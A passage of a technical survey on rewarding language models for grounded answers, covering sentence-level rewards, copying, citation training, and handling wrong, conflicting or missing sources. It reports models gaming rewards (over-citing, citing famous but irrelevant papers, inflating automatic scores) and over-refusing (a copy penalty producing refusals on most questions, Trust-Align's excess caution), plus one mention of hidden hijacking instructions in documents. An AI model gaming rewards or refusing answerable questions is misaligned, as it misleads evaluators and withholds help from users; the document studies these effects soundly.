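| A | "The museum has visitors." | 0 (vacuous) | +1 | −1 |
| A | "Children don't pay." | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | "Its building used to be a customs house." | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | "You can't visit on a Monday." | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| B | "It has a café." | 0 (unsupported) | −1 | −1 |

Under GRPO, answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B a reward of ⅔, so all of A becomes more probable and all of B less probable, including B's two useful sentences. Under ASC, the three useful sentences become more probable, whichever answer they are in. A refusal that the checker would accept given only the question counts as vacuous and gets the lowest advantage in the group.

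Pham and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Llama models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and tested each on five sets of questions, three of which were not used in training. The table gives the averages for Qwen3.5-9B. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, judged the errors in authored sentences. "Sentence reward" is a simpler version of ASC. It still compares sentences with one another, but it drops the first two tests and gives every supported sentence the same credit.

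| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

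The copy penalty gives the lowest error rate by far, but that figure is misleading by itself because the model declines four questions in five and so has few chances to be wrong. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC reduced the error rate by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%. In all 20, the model copied less, wrote a smaller share of vacuous sentences and refused less often than before training.

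ASC isn't clearly better at preventing errors, though. On the other three models, the simpler sentence reward had a slightly lower average error rate. ASC's advantage is that the model keeps writing its own sentences instead of copying. When Pham and colleagues removed the copy test, the copy share of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 22% to 33%, above its level before training. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the held-out sets, rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

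Human annotators confirmed the drop in errors. For each of 250 everyday questions, they labelled one authored sentence from Llama 3.1 8B's answer before training and one from its answer after, without knowing which model had written which. They found 33.2% of the earlier sentences and 24.8% of the later ones unsupported, on questions whose passages are often a poor match.

The evidence that readers get better answers is weaker. Two language models that compared whole answers preferred ASC's to the untrained model's 51% and 49% of the time, which is effectively no preference. Human annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference that could be chance. They preferred ASC's answers to those from GRPO with the KL penalty by 28 to 14. This suggests that ASC avoids the damage that the other rewards do, rather than that it makes answers noticeably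 better.

The copy test compares only strings of words. "The museum first opened in 1931 inside a former customs house" counts as fully authored because it shares no run of five words with the leaflet. A model could learn to pass the test by changing a word here and there, but these models didn't. They wrote fewer near-copies after training than before in 17 of the 20 combinations, perhaps because changing a few words is no easier for them than rephrasing. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to do this, but nobody has tested either.

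A more practical problem is that ASC doesn't reward justified refusals. Gemma classified about 85% of the untrained models' refusals as responses to questions that the passages didn't answer. Models trained with ASC answered most of those questions, but the judge usually preferred the refusal, and ASC won only 32% of 181 such comparisons. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals.

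### When copying is the better choice

Other researchers deliberately train models to copy. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025; ICLR 2026), Long, Wu and colleagues start from the same fact as Pham and colleagues, that the models in RAGTruth that copied more had fewer unsupported words in their answers. Long and colleagues take this as a reason to encourage copying, since a quotation can't distort its source through paraphrase and a reader can find it there.

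They first prompt a model to write three kinds of answer that copy heavily from the passage. One puts relevant sentences in a sensible order, and another adds short links between them. For the third, a second model criticizes drafts until enough of the text comes from the passage. Software filters these and three ordinary answers for faithfulness, relevance, fluency and amount of copying, and a language model ranks those that remain. The best copying answer, with the correct conclusion added at the end, becomes the chosen answer for DPO. The other copying answers get a wrong conclusion and become rejected answers, as do the ordinary answers.

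Training on only 365 questions, each giving about five pairs, produced large gains. On FaithEval's questions with false documents, Llama 3 8B chose the document's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% after Context-DPO, which used 18,000 questions. This comparison is uneven because 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though Long and colleagues left those out of the test. The results on ConFiQA are better evidence because they didn't train on it. Their model scored 81% to 87% on ConFiQA's three parts, compared with 64% to 67% for CANOE, Si and colleagues' method.

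Copying may not fully explain the gains. When Long and colleagues built the pairs from ordinary answers only, the trained model did worse, so copying helped. But when they left out the added conclusions, accuracy often dropped almost to the untrained model's. Much of what the model learned may have been to commit to the answer in the document.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure success differently. Long and colleagues test whether the model reaches the known answer, so copying an irrelevant sentence doesn't help, whereas under a reward for supported sentences it scores as well as copying the right one. Long and colleagues also warn against "blind copying", citing a method called CoCoLex. With this method, Llama 3 8B took 99% of its words from the passage but gave the expected answer on FaithEval only 17.9% of the time.

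Copying suits questions that a passage answers directly, especially where the exact wording matters, as with a contract clause or a drug dose. It helps much less when the answer has to come from several passages or from indirect evidence. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed on what the evidence showed, Long and colleagues' training raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 75% to 87%. Where the experts had at first disagreed, its accuracy rose only from 49% to 51%, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly. For those questions the model has to write its own sentences, so a reward like ASC makes more sense. Copying also doesn't correct errors in a passage, as Long and colleagues acknowledge.

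Readers notice when a quotation is irrelevant. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) compared search engines that write answers with citations and found that those whose citations most reliably supported the text had the lowest ratings for usefulness. The correlation was −0.96, although it rests on only a few systems. Bing Chat had the most reliable citations and the lowest rating, partly because it copied irrelevant statements from the pages it cited. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, software that replaced unsupported claims with sentences from the source made a related error. It replaced a claim about a business's ambiance with a sentence about its menu, so the new text was faithful to the source but changed the subject.

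A system that only quotes still has to choose what to quote, which is hard. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for research papers that returns only exact passages. It can't invent a sentence, but a reader who sees only the quotations can't tell what it left out. Researchers marked the most relevant text in 100 pairs of a query and a section of a paper. In one section they marked a single sentence, 92 characters out of about 4,700, and in another they marked three quarters of the text. The best system, a small trained classifier, scored 53.6 on an F1 measure of how well its words matched the researchers' selection, and the best large language model scored 48.7. The researchers found many of these choices difficult and subjective, so some of the mismatch may be disagreement rather than error.

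## Training models to cite their sources

Many systems follow each sentence with a marker such as [1] that points to a numbered document in the prompt, so that a reader can check one claim without reading all the documents. The marker can point to the wrong document even when the sentence is correct, so a developer who wants good citations has to reward them separately.

### Citation recall and precision

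Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their cited documents, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. Suppose the prompt contains the museum's leaflet [1], a town history that dates the customs house to 1850 [2], and a bus timetable [3]. The model writes three sentences:

| Sentence | Do the citations support it? | Citations that count |
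|---|---|---|
| "The museum opened in 1931 in a customs house built in 1850 [1][2]." | Yes, together | [1] and [2] |
| "It closes on Mondays [1][3]." | Yes | [1] |
| "It has a café [1]." | No | None |

Recall is two sentences out of three, or 67%. Precision is three citations out of five, or 60%. A model that cited every document after every sentence would have high recall and low precision.

A sentence may need two citations even though neither document supports all of it. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts a citation as irrelevant only if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations together can. If all the citations together fail to support the sentence, none of them counts. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 has a precision of 39.5 under this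 rule and 72.3 under the paper's own, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### From WebGPT to ALCE

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early models trained to give evidence for their answers. Both learned from human preferences between answers, and GopherCite drew its evidence from Google results. Huang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) that the reward models behind both systems rated only the overall quality of an answer. Other researchers found the work hard to reproduce because it relied on closed models, commercial search engines and human graders.

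Gao and colleagues built the ALCE benchmark to automate the grading. It has 1,000 questions from each of three collections: ASQA; QAMPARI, whose answers are lists; and ELI5, which consists mostly of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. An entailment model scores the citations, and it matched human verdicts 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. With five passages in its prompt, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 and a precision of 72.5 on ASQA, but only about 50 for each on ELI5.

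High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. A system that copied the start of the top search result and cited it got nearly perfect citation scores, so ALCE also measures correctness and fluency. Choosing answers by their automatic citation score inflates that score. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers from ChatGPT and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points on a sample of ASQA questions, but recall as judged by people rose by 4.6. On ELI5 the two gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

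### A reward for every sentence and citation

Huang and colleagues turned these measures into a training signal. Llama 2 7B rarely cited anything, even after seeing examples in its prompt, so they first used SFT on cited answers from ChatGPT. They then gave a reward of +0.2 or −0.2 for each of the following:

- each known point that a good answer should contain, depending on whether the answer includes it
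- each sentence, depending on whether its cited passages support it
- each citation, depending on whether it helps to support its sentence

In the museum answer, the sentence about Mondays receives a reward of +0.2, and its citation marker [3] receives −0.2. As in RLFH, each reward applies at a particular point in the answer. The sentence reward applies at the sentence's last token, and the citation reward applies at the marker's closing bracket.

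The best recipe began with rejection sampling, in which software builds an answer sentence by sentence, keeps the highest-scoring partial answers, and uses the winner for SFT. Reinforcement learning followed. The last two rows below both use rejection sampling and then reinforcement learning, but with one reward per answer the software ranks complete answers instead of partial ones:

| Model | ASQA recall | ASQA precision | ELI5 recall | ELI5 precision |
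|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, prompted | 74.7 | 71.0 | 50.9 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B after SFT | 74.8 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| With one reward per answer | 74.9 | 69.4 | 55.6 | 50.6 |
| With separate rewards | 77.8 | 76.3 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

The version with separate rewards gained most in precision. Correctness and citations also each need their own reward. A version that rewarded only the known points had a citation recall of 49.5 on ASQA, compared with 77.7 with all three rewards.

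On ExpertQA, which Huang and colleagues left out of training, better citations didn't make the claims more accurate. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51% to 66%, while the share of claims that were factually correct stayed at about 84%. In a sample of 30 answers, 63% of the citation errors came from misreading a passage or combining passages wrongly. Another 32% were irrelevant citations, some attached to answers that the model had apparently written from memory.

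If the developer already knows which documents an answer needs, software can compute the reward by counting how many of the required markers appear. This takes less compute than using a checker, but it measures only whether the model mentions the right documents. If the museum question requires [1] and [2], the answer above gets full marks despite its false citation for the café.

### Answers first, refusals second

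A model that must cite its sources also needs a way to respond when no document contains the answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala et al., 2025) used GRPO in two stages and found it better to teach this behavior after the model had learned to answer and cite.

The first stage has 300 questions, all answerable from the documents. A statement containing a known answer earns 1 point if its citation is correct and 0 if it isn't. Any answer in the required output format earns 2 more points. The second stage has 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward of up to 1 point for refusing an unanswerable question and 0.5 for attempting an answerable one.

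Sim and colleagues report a Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores for correct answers, citations, and the decision to answer or refuse. The table gives it for ExpertQA, which they didn't use in training, and for models that reason in writing before they answer:

| Model | Untrained | Stage 1 only | Stage 2 only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
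| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 30.6 | 47.1 |

For Qwen3-8B, both stages together raised the citation score from 42.7 to 57.1 and the refusal score from 43.7 to 60.9. The score for correct answers fell slightly, from 40.3 to 39.6, and the share of questions the model attempted fell from 83% to 53%. The gains therefore came from better citations and more selective answering, not from finding more answers.

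The method was less reliable for models that answer without written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B went from answering almost nothing to answering every question, including the unanswerable ones. Without the penalty for bad citations, Qwen3-8B stopped refusing to answer, and its refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0 to 22.8. This effect is hard to predict from the formula, because the penalty applies only to statements that contain a known answer. The smaller Qwen3-4B did slightly better overall without the penalty.

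For these models, training on about 27,000 examples built with GPT-4 usually worked better than GRPO alone. Adding GRPO afterwards raised the average Trust-Score on ELI5 by about 4% but lowered it on QAMPARI by 7% to 10%. Sim and colleagues suggest that the strict reward made the models list only one or two safe answers when the documents contained more.

### When the citation comes after the answer

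A cited passage can support a sentence without having influenced it. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an adapter, a small set of extra parameters for an 8-billion-parameter model, that adds citations to finished answers. On the ALCE benchmark, it was given answers from Llama 3.1 70B with the citations removed, and its citations had an F1 of 59.8, compared with 59.7 for Llama's own. But the adapter's citations can't show which passages Llama relied on, because a different model chose them afterwards.

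A single model can do the same thing. It can write from memory that the museum opened in 1931, then cite the leaflet because the leaflet agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped lead the model to write it. The rest of the field uses "faithful" less strictly, requiring only that the document support the statement.

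How the model found the year matters if the museum later corrects its leaflet to 1932, though a reader who only wants to confirm the year may not care. After the correction, a model that relies on the leaflet will change its answer, while one that relies on memory may repeat 1931 and cite a leaflet that now contradicts it.

To look for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, answer questions with citations. They then appended short statements from the answers, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", to other documents and asked the questions again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had originally marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had originally cited it for something else.

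Wallat and colleagues' experiment shows that matching words can attract citations, at least in the one model they tested. It doesn't establish their conclusion that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, because it measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how often an ordinary citation has no causal role. A relevant document with the right name added to it may also be reasonable to cite.

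### Deleting the cited text

A more direct test is to delete a passage and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the same sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this to any finished answer:

1. Software deletes a random selection of sentences from the documents and computes the probability of the original statement. It repeats this with many different selections.
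2. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the statement's log-odds from which sentences remain. The fitting method sets most sentences' weights to zero.
3. The sentences with the largest weights are those that did most to produce the statement.

In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for *ContextCite* to analyze a text of 98 sentences. If the model wrote a fact from memory, no sentence should get a large weight. If it misread a sentence, that sentence should get a large weight even though it doesn't support the statement. A search for supporting passages would miss that sentence. In tests where a document contained a hidden instruction meant to hijack the model, *ContextCite* ranked that instruction as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

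Running the model dozens of times per answer is expensive. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, instead train the model to produce such citations directly. CTRL-RAG deletes documents to reward the answer, while *SelfCite* keeps the answer fixed and rewards its citations. For a statement r, a full context C and cited sentences E, it adds two quantities:

drop = log P(r | C) − log P(r | C without E)

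hold = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C)

The drop is large if the statement needs the cited text. The hold is high if the cited text is enough by itself. The full-context terms cancel, leaving

reward = log P(r | E) − log P(r | C without E)

Suppose the statement "The museum opened in 1931" has a log-probability of −4 with all the documents. With invented figures for the other cases, the rewards might be:

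| Cited text | Log-probability with only that text | Log-probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence giving the year | −5 | −14 | 9 |
| The bus timetable | −14 | −4 | −10 |
| All the documents | −4 | −14 | 10 |

Citing everything scores highest, because it keeps all the useful text and deletes all of it in the comparison. The formula alone therefore rewards citing too much, so Chuang and colleagues had to limit citations in other ways.

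The starting model was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations, and software kept the set with the highest reward, usually excluding sets with more than 384 tokens of cited text. Each preference pair used the answer with the improved citations as the chosen response and the original answer as the rejected one. About 2,000 questions were enough for training, which used SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

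On LongBench-Cite, a set of tasks with long documents, training raised average citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten citation sets without training gave 77.5, and doing both gave 79.1. *ContextCite* scored 68.9 on the same tasks with 256 rounds of deletion, though with a different model. Training barely changed the correctness of the model's answers, which went from 69.6 to 69.8.

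Before training, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby citations to rejected answers that cited less text than the chosen ones. The table shows what happened without this step on HotpotQA, whose questions need several documents:

| Training | Recall | Precision | Average length of cited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 77.9 | 84 tokens |
| Pairs with balanced length | 69.4 | 82.3 | 106 tokens |
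| Pairs without balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 153 tokens |

Even with balanced pairs, raising the number of examples from 2,000 to 8,000 lengthened the cited text to 195 tokens and lowered F1 almost to its starting level. Pairs made by randomly shifting the original citations cut F1 from 64.1 to about 42, probably because random shifts don't resemble the model's own mistakes.

GPT-4o graded these citations on whether they support the statements, so the scores show that a causal reward can improve support. They don't measure how often the trained model still answers from memory and finds a citation afterwards.

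### A reward for references that exist

An even narrower reward asks only whether a cited work is real. In a student project at Stanford, Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions from memory and list its references. Software looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. For N references, the reward was

R = (N_valid − 2 × N_invalid) ÷ N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

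An answer with no references got a reward of −1. After training with GRPO, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7% on 40 new questions, with four answers to each. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while the number of references per answer hardly changed. The share of references with a DOI, a paper's identification number, fell from 54% to 14%, probably because a made-up DOI can lead to the wrong paper.

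The model found real papers partly by favouring famous ones. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The reward did not depend on whether a paper was relevant.

The model could also have earned a higher average reward by citing nothing, but it didn't learn to do so. Goyal set the reward for an answer without references at −1 to discourage such answers, but an answer with references scores above −1 only if more than a third of them are real. The average answer scored −1.56 before training and −1.31 after. Perhaps the model almost never left out references, which would have left GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Using a larger model reduced invented references more than this training did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama without this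 training invented 68.5% of its references.

### Do readers find well-cited answers more useful?

The strong negative correlation between citation precision and usefulness in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* comes from human ratings of four search engines in early 2023:

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
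| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

The usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points, and the engines differ in many ways besides their citations. Still, YouChat had the highest rating even though its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine, so raters apparently didn't mark an answer down much for missing evidence.

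Other results suggest that good citations don't have to make answers less useful. When Gao and colleagues had people rate answers to ELI5 questions, every system scored between 3.5 and 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness, while citation recall ranged from 13% to 60%. Agnoli and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, which used physicians' criteria instead of readers' impressions, found no sign of a trade-off either.

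## What a model should do when sources are wrong, conflicting or silent

A well-cited answer can still be wrong, because a citation leads only to a document and the document may contain a mistake. Suppose the museum really opened in 1934 and the model remembers this correctly. The leaflet in the prompt might give 1931 by mistake, a second leaflet might disagree with the first, or the only leaflet might not mention the year. Each case has at least three defensible answers:

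| Case | Strict faithfulness | Factuality | Open disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaflet wrongly gives 1931 | "1931" | "1934" | "The leaflet gives 1931, but I believe it was 1934." |
| One leaflet gives 1931, another 1934 | "The leaflets disagree: 1931 or 1934." | "1934" | "The leaflets give 1931 and 1934. I believe 1934 is right." |
| No leaflet gives the year | "The leaflet doesn't give the year." | "1934" | "The leaflet doesn't give the year. From memory, it was 1934." |

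Whether a model should repeat or correct a source's error depends on the task. Someone who asks for a summary of the leaflet wants to know what is in it, so a summary that gives 1934 misreports it. The same goes for translating a contract or copying figures from a company's accounts, where a silent correction could hide an error the reader is looking for. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) links silent changes of this kind to alignment training. A visitor who asks when the museum opened, however, wants the actual date, so "1931" is the wrong answer even though it matches the leaflet.

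Disclosure works for the visitor's question and does little harm in a summary if the model keeps its own view separate. Of the three options, only disclosure lets a reader catch the mistake when the model's memory is wrong. Yet many of the rewards described so far penalize it. "The leaflet gives 1931, but I believe it was 1934" contains one claim that the leaflet supports and one that it contradicts, so a reward based on the fraction of claims the source supports gives it 0.5, while plain "1931" gets 1.

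### When the document is wrong

Two benchmarks from 2024 give models false documents and score the results in opposite ways. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2024) counts an answer as correct if it follows the document. For about 1,000 school-level multiple-choice science questions, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt for the tested model includes an instruction to use only the information provided. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly from memory, but gave the document's answer only 47.5% of the time when shown the false text. People who read a sample of the texts found the expected answer 95% of the time, so the texts weren't hard to follow.

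Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, count it as an error to follow a false document. Their 1,294 questions cover drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. For each one they took a real passage containing the answer and altered it by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century in steps of 20. A name like Bob Green became Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface. They also recorded what each model answered without any passage, so they could pick out the cases in which only the memory or only the document was right:

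| Model | Document wrong, memory right: followed document | Document wrong, memory right: kept memory | Document right, memory wrong: followed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

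Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct documents equally often, but Claude Opus followed wrong ones half as often as GPT-4o did. A model can therefore follow fewer wrong documents without following fewer correct ones.

GPT-4o seems to follow documents too rarely on FaithEval and too often on ClashEval. Much of the difference probably comes from the kinds of fact being tested. Wu and colleagues found that models follow a document less often when they are more confident of their own answer and when the document is further from the truth. In the domain with the steepest trend, a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of the remembered answer cut the rate of following the document by about 4.5 points. A model is nearly certain that wood isn't magnetic, but much less certain of the maximum dose of a bladder drug. Real misprints also tend to be small. A leaflet with a date that is three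 years off is closer to the truth than any of the altered dates in ClashEval, so it would probably mislead a model more often.

These patterns suggest a fix that needs no training. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and software keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised accuracy for all three models Wu and colleagues tried it on, although the models also stuck to wrong answers from memory somewhat more often.

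Training a model not to repeat a source's mistakes is harder. The combined reward that Tan and colleagues use gives "1931" a score of 0 because it is wrong. But if the mistaken leaflet is the only supporting document, the correct answer, "1934", also gets 0. It gets no credit for using the evidence because the leaflet makes it less probable. With every answer in the group at 0, the model learns nothing, so the reward stops reinforcing the error but can't teach the model to correct it.

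### When documents disagree

FaithEval also has 1,500 questions with conflicting documents. Ming and colleagues joined each original passage to an altered copy that supports a different answer, and told the model to answer "conflict" if it found more than one answer. The GPT-4 models did so 89% of the time on average, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models only 6%. Most models could read either passage well enough by itself, so the difficulty lies in noticing and reporting both answers. Cohere's Command R, for example, scored 81% on the original passages and 88% on the altered ones.

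However, telling a model to watch for conflicts can lower its accuracy when there are none, because it will sometimes find a conflict that isn't there. When Ming and colleagues added this instruction to questions whose passages didn't conflict, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

Without such an instruction, a model may choose one source and ignore the other. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* reports that models readily accept a coherent document that contradicts their memory, but strongly favour evidence that agrees with their memory when they see both kinds of evidence. A model with 1934 in its memory would choose the second leaflet and cite it. Checkers such as MiniCheck, which accept a claim if any document supports it, would pass this answer, so a reward built on them gives no extra credit for mentioning the first leaflet.

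### When documents don't contain the answer

FaithEval includes 2,400 unanswerable questions, created by having a language model rewrite each passage to remove the evidence for the answer. The prompt told models to reply "unknown" if the information was missing. Every model scored lower than on the original passages, with drops ranging from 13.6 percentage points to 68.4 for the medium-sized Phi-3, which fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, but the best model still reached only 71.8%.

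In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied questions whose documents were inadequate even though no one had tampered with them. They call a context sufficient if the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question, even a false one. A leaflet with a misprint is therefore sufficient, but two leaflets that disagree are not unless something in them resolves the disagreement. Under this definition, a person or model can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

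Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to sort questions from three datasets by whether the context was sufficient to answer them. In one dataset, Musique, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the passages come with the dataset. Models also abstained less often when given documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text in the prompt makes a model more confident, even if the text doesn't settle the question.

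Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient isn't a good rule either, since the leading models answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some were facts learned in training. Others combined facts learned in training with information from the documents. For example, one question was about the sitcom role of a film's star. The documents listed the film's actresses, and the model had to supply the role one of them had played. Under a strict faithfulness standard, such an answer is an error, even though it would be useful to the person who asked.

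Joren and colleagues therefore leave the main model unchanged and add a small statistical model that predicts errors from two signals, the sufficiency label and the main model's stated confidence. A developer sets the threshold for abstaining, which can be strict for medical questions and looser for others. Among the questions the main model answered, this method raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%. Fine-tuning on examples with "I don't know" as the answer worked less well. It made one Mistral model abstain more but also answer fewer questions correctly, and the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

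### Training justified refusals

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, had more success with preference pairs. They introduced the Trust-Score, which includes a measure of justified refusal. That measure averages two F1 scores, one for answering the questions that the documents can answer and one for refusing the rest.

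To score well on their version of the ASQA test set, a model has to distinguish the 610 answerable questions from the 338 unanswerable ones. A model that answers every question has an F1 of 78.3 for answering, because it misses no answerable questions and 64% of the questions it answers are answerable. Its F1 for refusing is 0, so its overall score, the average of the two, is 39.15. A model that refuses every question scores 26.3.

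Song and colleagues' training method, Trust-Align, builds its pairs as follows:

1. They collect about 10,000 questions and find five documents for each that together contain as much of the answer as the top 100 search results.
2. They mix relevant and irrelevant documents in different combinations, which gives about 70,000 prompts. In the unanswerable ones, the documents resemble the relevant ones but don't support the answer.
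3. For answerable prompts, GPT-4 writes the chosen answer from known facts and citations. For the others, the chosen answer is a refusal.
4. A fine-tuned Llama 2 7B answers all the prompts. About 40,000 of its answers contain errors, such as unjustified refusals, unjustified answers or bad citations, and the worst half supply the rejected answers for 19,000 pairs.

The table shows results on ASQA for Llama 3 8B. FRONT is an earlier method for training citations.

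| Training | Questions answered | Justified refusal | Correct answers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONT | 99.1% | 41.6 | 62.3 | 66.1 |
| SFT only | 69.0% | 66.1 | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Trust-Align | 56.4% | 65.5 | 53.9 | 88.3 |
| Trust-Align without unanswerable questions | 100% | 39.2 | 56.5 | 81.4 |

Without unanswerable questions in its training data, the model never refused to answer. SFT taught refusal just as well as DPO, which had the added benefit of improving citations. Trust-Align makes the model overly cautious. It attempted only 56% of the questions, although the documents could answer 64%, which is partly why its score for correct answers is below FRONT's. Song and colleagues note that in many applications the model should use its memory, but their method teaches only strict faithfulness, so the model treats a question as unanswerable if the documents don't answer it.

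In *GRACE: Reinforcement Learning for Grounded Response and Abstention under Contextual Evidence* (January 2026), Zhao, Zhu and colleagues train a model to be open about whether the documents are sufficient to answer a question. If they are, the model should quote the key evidence and answer. If they aren't, it should say so and may then offer its best guess from memory.

They start with questions for which people have already marked the supporting passages and the key sentences in them. Several search programs retrieve passages for each question. Software makes sure the supporting passages are present in a random half of the resulting prompts, and replaces them with distracting ones in the other half. Because the distractors come from real searches, the model can't spot an unanswerable question just by noticing that the passages are off-topic.

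The reward has gates. An answer in the wrong format gets 0. One in the right format gets 0.5, plus 1 if the model judged correctly whether the evidence was sufficient. An answer that correctly relies on the evidence also earns up to c more, depending on how closely the quoted evidence and the final answer match the known ones. With c set to 1 for illustration, the museum question would be scored like this:

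| Leaflet | Model's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 1931 | Quotes the right sentence, answers "1931" | 2.5 |
| Gives 1931 | States that the evidence is insufficient, guesses "1931" | 0.5 |
| Doesn't give the year | States that the evidence is insufficient, guesses "1934" | 1.5 |
| Doesn't give the year | States that the evidence is insufficient, guesses "1850" | 1.5 |
| Doesn't give the year | Quotes an irrelevant sentence, answers "1934" | 0.5 |

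Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave the guess no effect on the reward, so that the model wouldn't learn to rely on its memory, but this also means that training does nothing to improve the guesses. The formula also favours answering from the evidence over declaring it insufficient. If p is the chance that the evidence is sufficient, the expected reward is 0.5 + p(1 + c) for relying on it and 1.5 − p for declaring it insufficient, so relying on it is better when p is above 1 ÷ (2 + c). A model that expects to earn the full c of 1 should therefore answer from the evidence whenever it thinks the chance that the evidence is sufficient is above one in three.

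Zhao and colleagues tested the method on QASPER, which has questions about research papers, and HotpotQA. Each cell shows the score before and after training. An unanswerable question counts as correct if the model signals that the evidence is insufficient:

| Model and test | Answerable, correct | Unanswerable, correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, QASPER | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% | 60.5% → 74.6% |
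| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% | 75.2% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% | 50.6% → 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% | 58.3% → 66.7% |

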